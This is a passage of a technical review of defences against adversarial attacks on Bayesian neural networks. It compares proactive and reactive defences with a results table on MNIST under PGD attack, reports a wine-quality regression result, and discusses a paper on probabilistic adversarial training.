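Adversarial training, which trains an ordinary network on attacked copies of the data, is a limiting case of the proactive defence. The proof uses a single set of weights with a flat prior and a channel that always produces the worst input for the observed class. But this channel depends on the class, which the framework's definition does not allow. If each class has its own worst input, the likelihoods again need not add up to one.

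The paper tested the defences on MNIST with BNNs trained by VI. The attack was PGD with a Euclidean radius of 2. The last column gives the negative log-likelihood on original images, where lower is better:

| Defence | Original accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% | 0.12 |
| Training on one-step attacks | 87% | 14% | 2.82 |
| The same with random noise | 96% | 67% | 0.37 |
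| Training on a mixture of random attacks | 97% | 70% | 0.22 |
| Reactive, equal network weights | 87% | 77% | 10.18 |
| Reactive, adjusted network weights | 89% | 81% | 3.46 |

Adding noise to the attacks made a large difference. However, the ordinary adversarial training in the comparison used one-step attacks, whereas the standard method uses multi-step PGD. The results therefore do not show that a random channel is better than strong adversarial training.

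The two reactive defences had the highest accuracy under attack but gave poor probabilities. Both had a worse negative log-likelihood than the 2.3 a model would get by giving every digit a probability of 0.1. Poor probabilities matter for decisions with unequal losses, because the expected losses depend on them.

The proactive defence also worked in regression. On wine-quality data, PGD raised the typical error of an undefended BNN from 0.75 to 15.2. After training against a neural network that had learned to generate attacks, the error was 0.79 on the original data and 0.90 under PGD.

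Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, also train against a distribution of altered inputs. Their classifier is an ordinary network with one set of weights, so the method does not address posteriors or Bayes decisions, but its results show that average and worst-case stability can conflict. The method gives less weight to the most harmful examples during training. Compared with standard adversarial training, this raised one CIFAR-10 network's share of correct predictions under strong random noise from 77.0% to 80.6%, but lowered its accuracy under PGD attacks from 45.8% to 32.5%.
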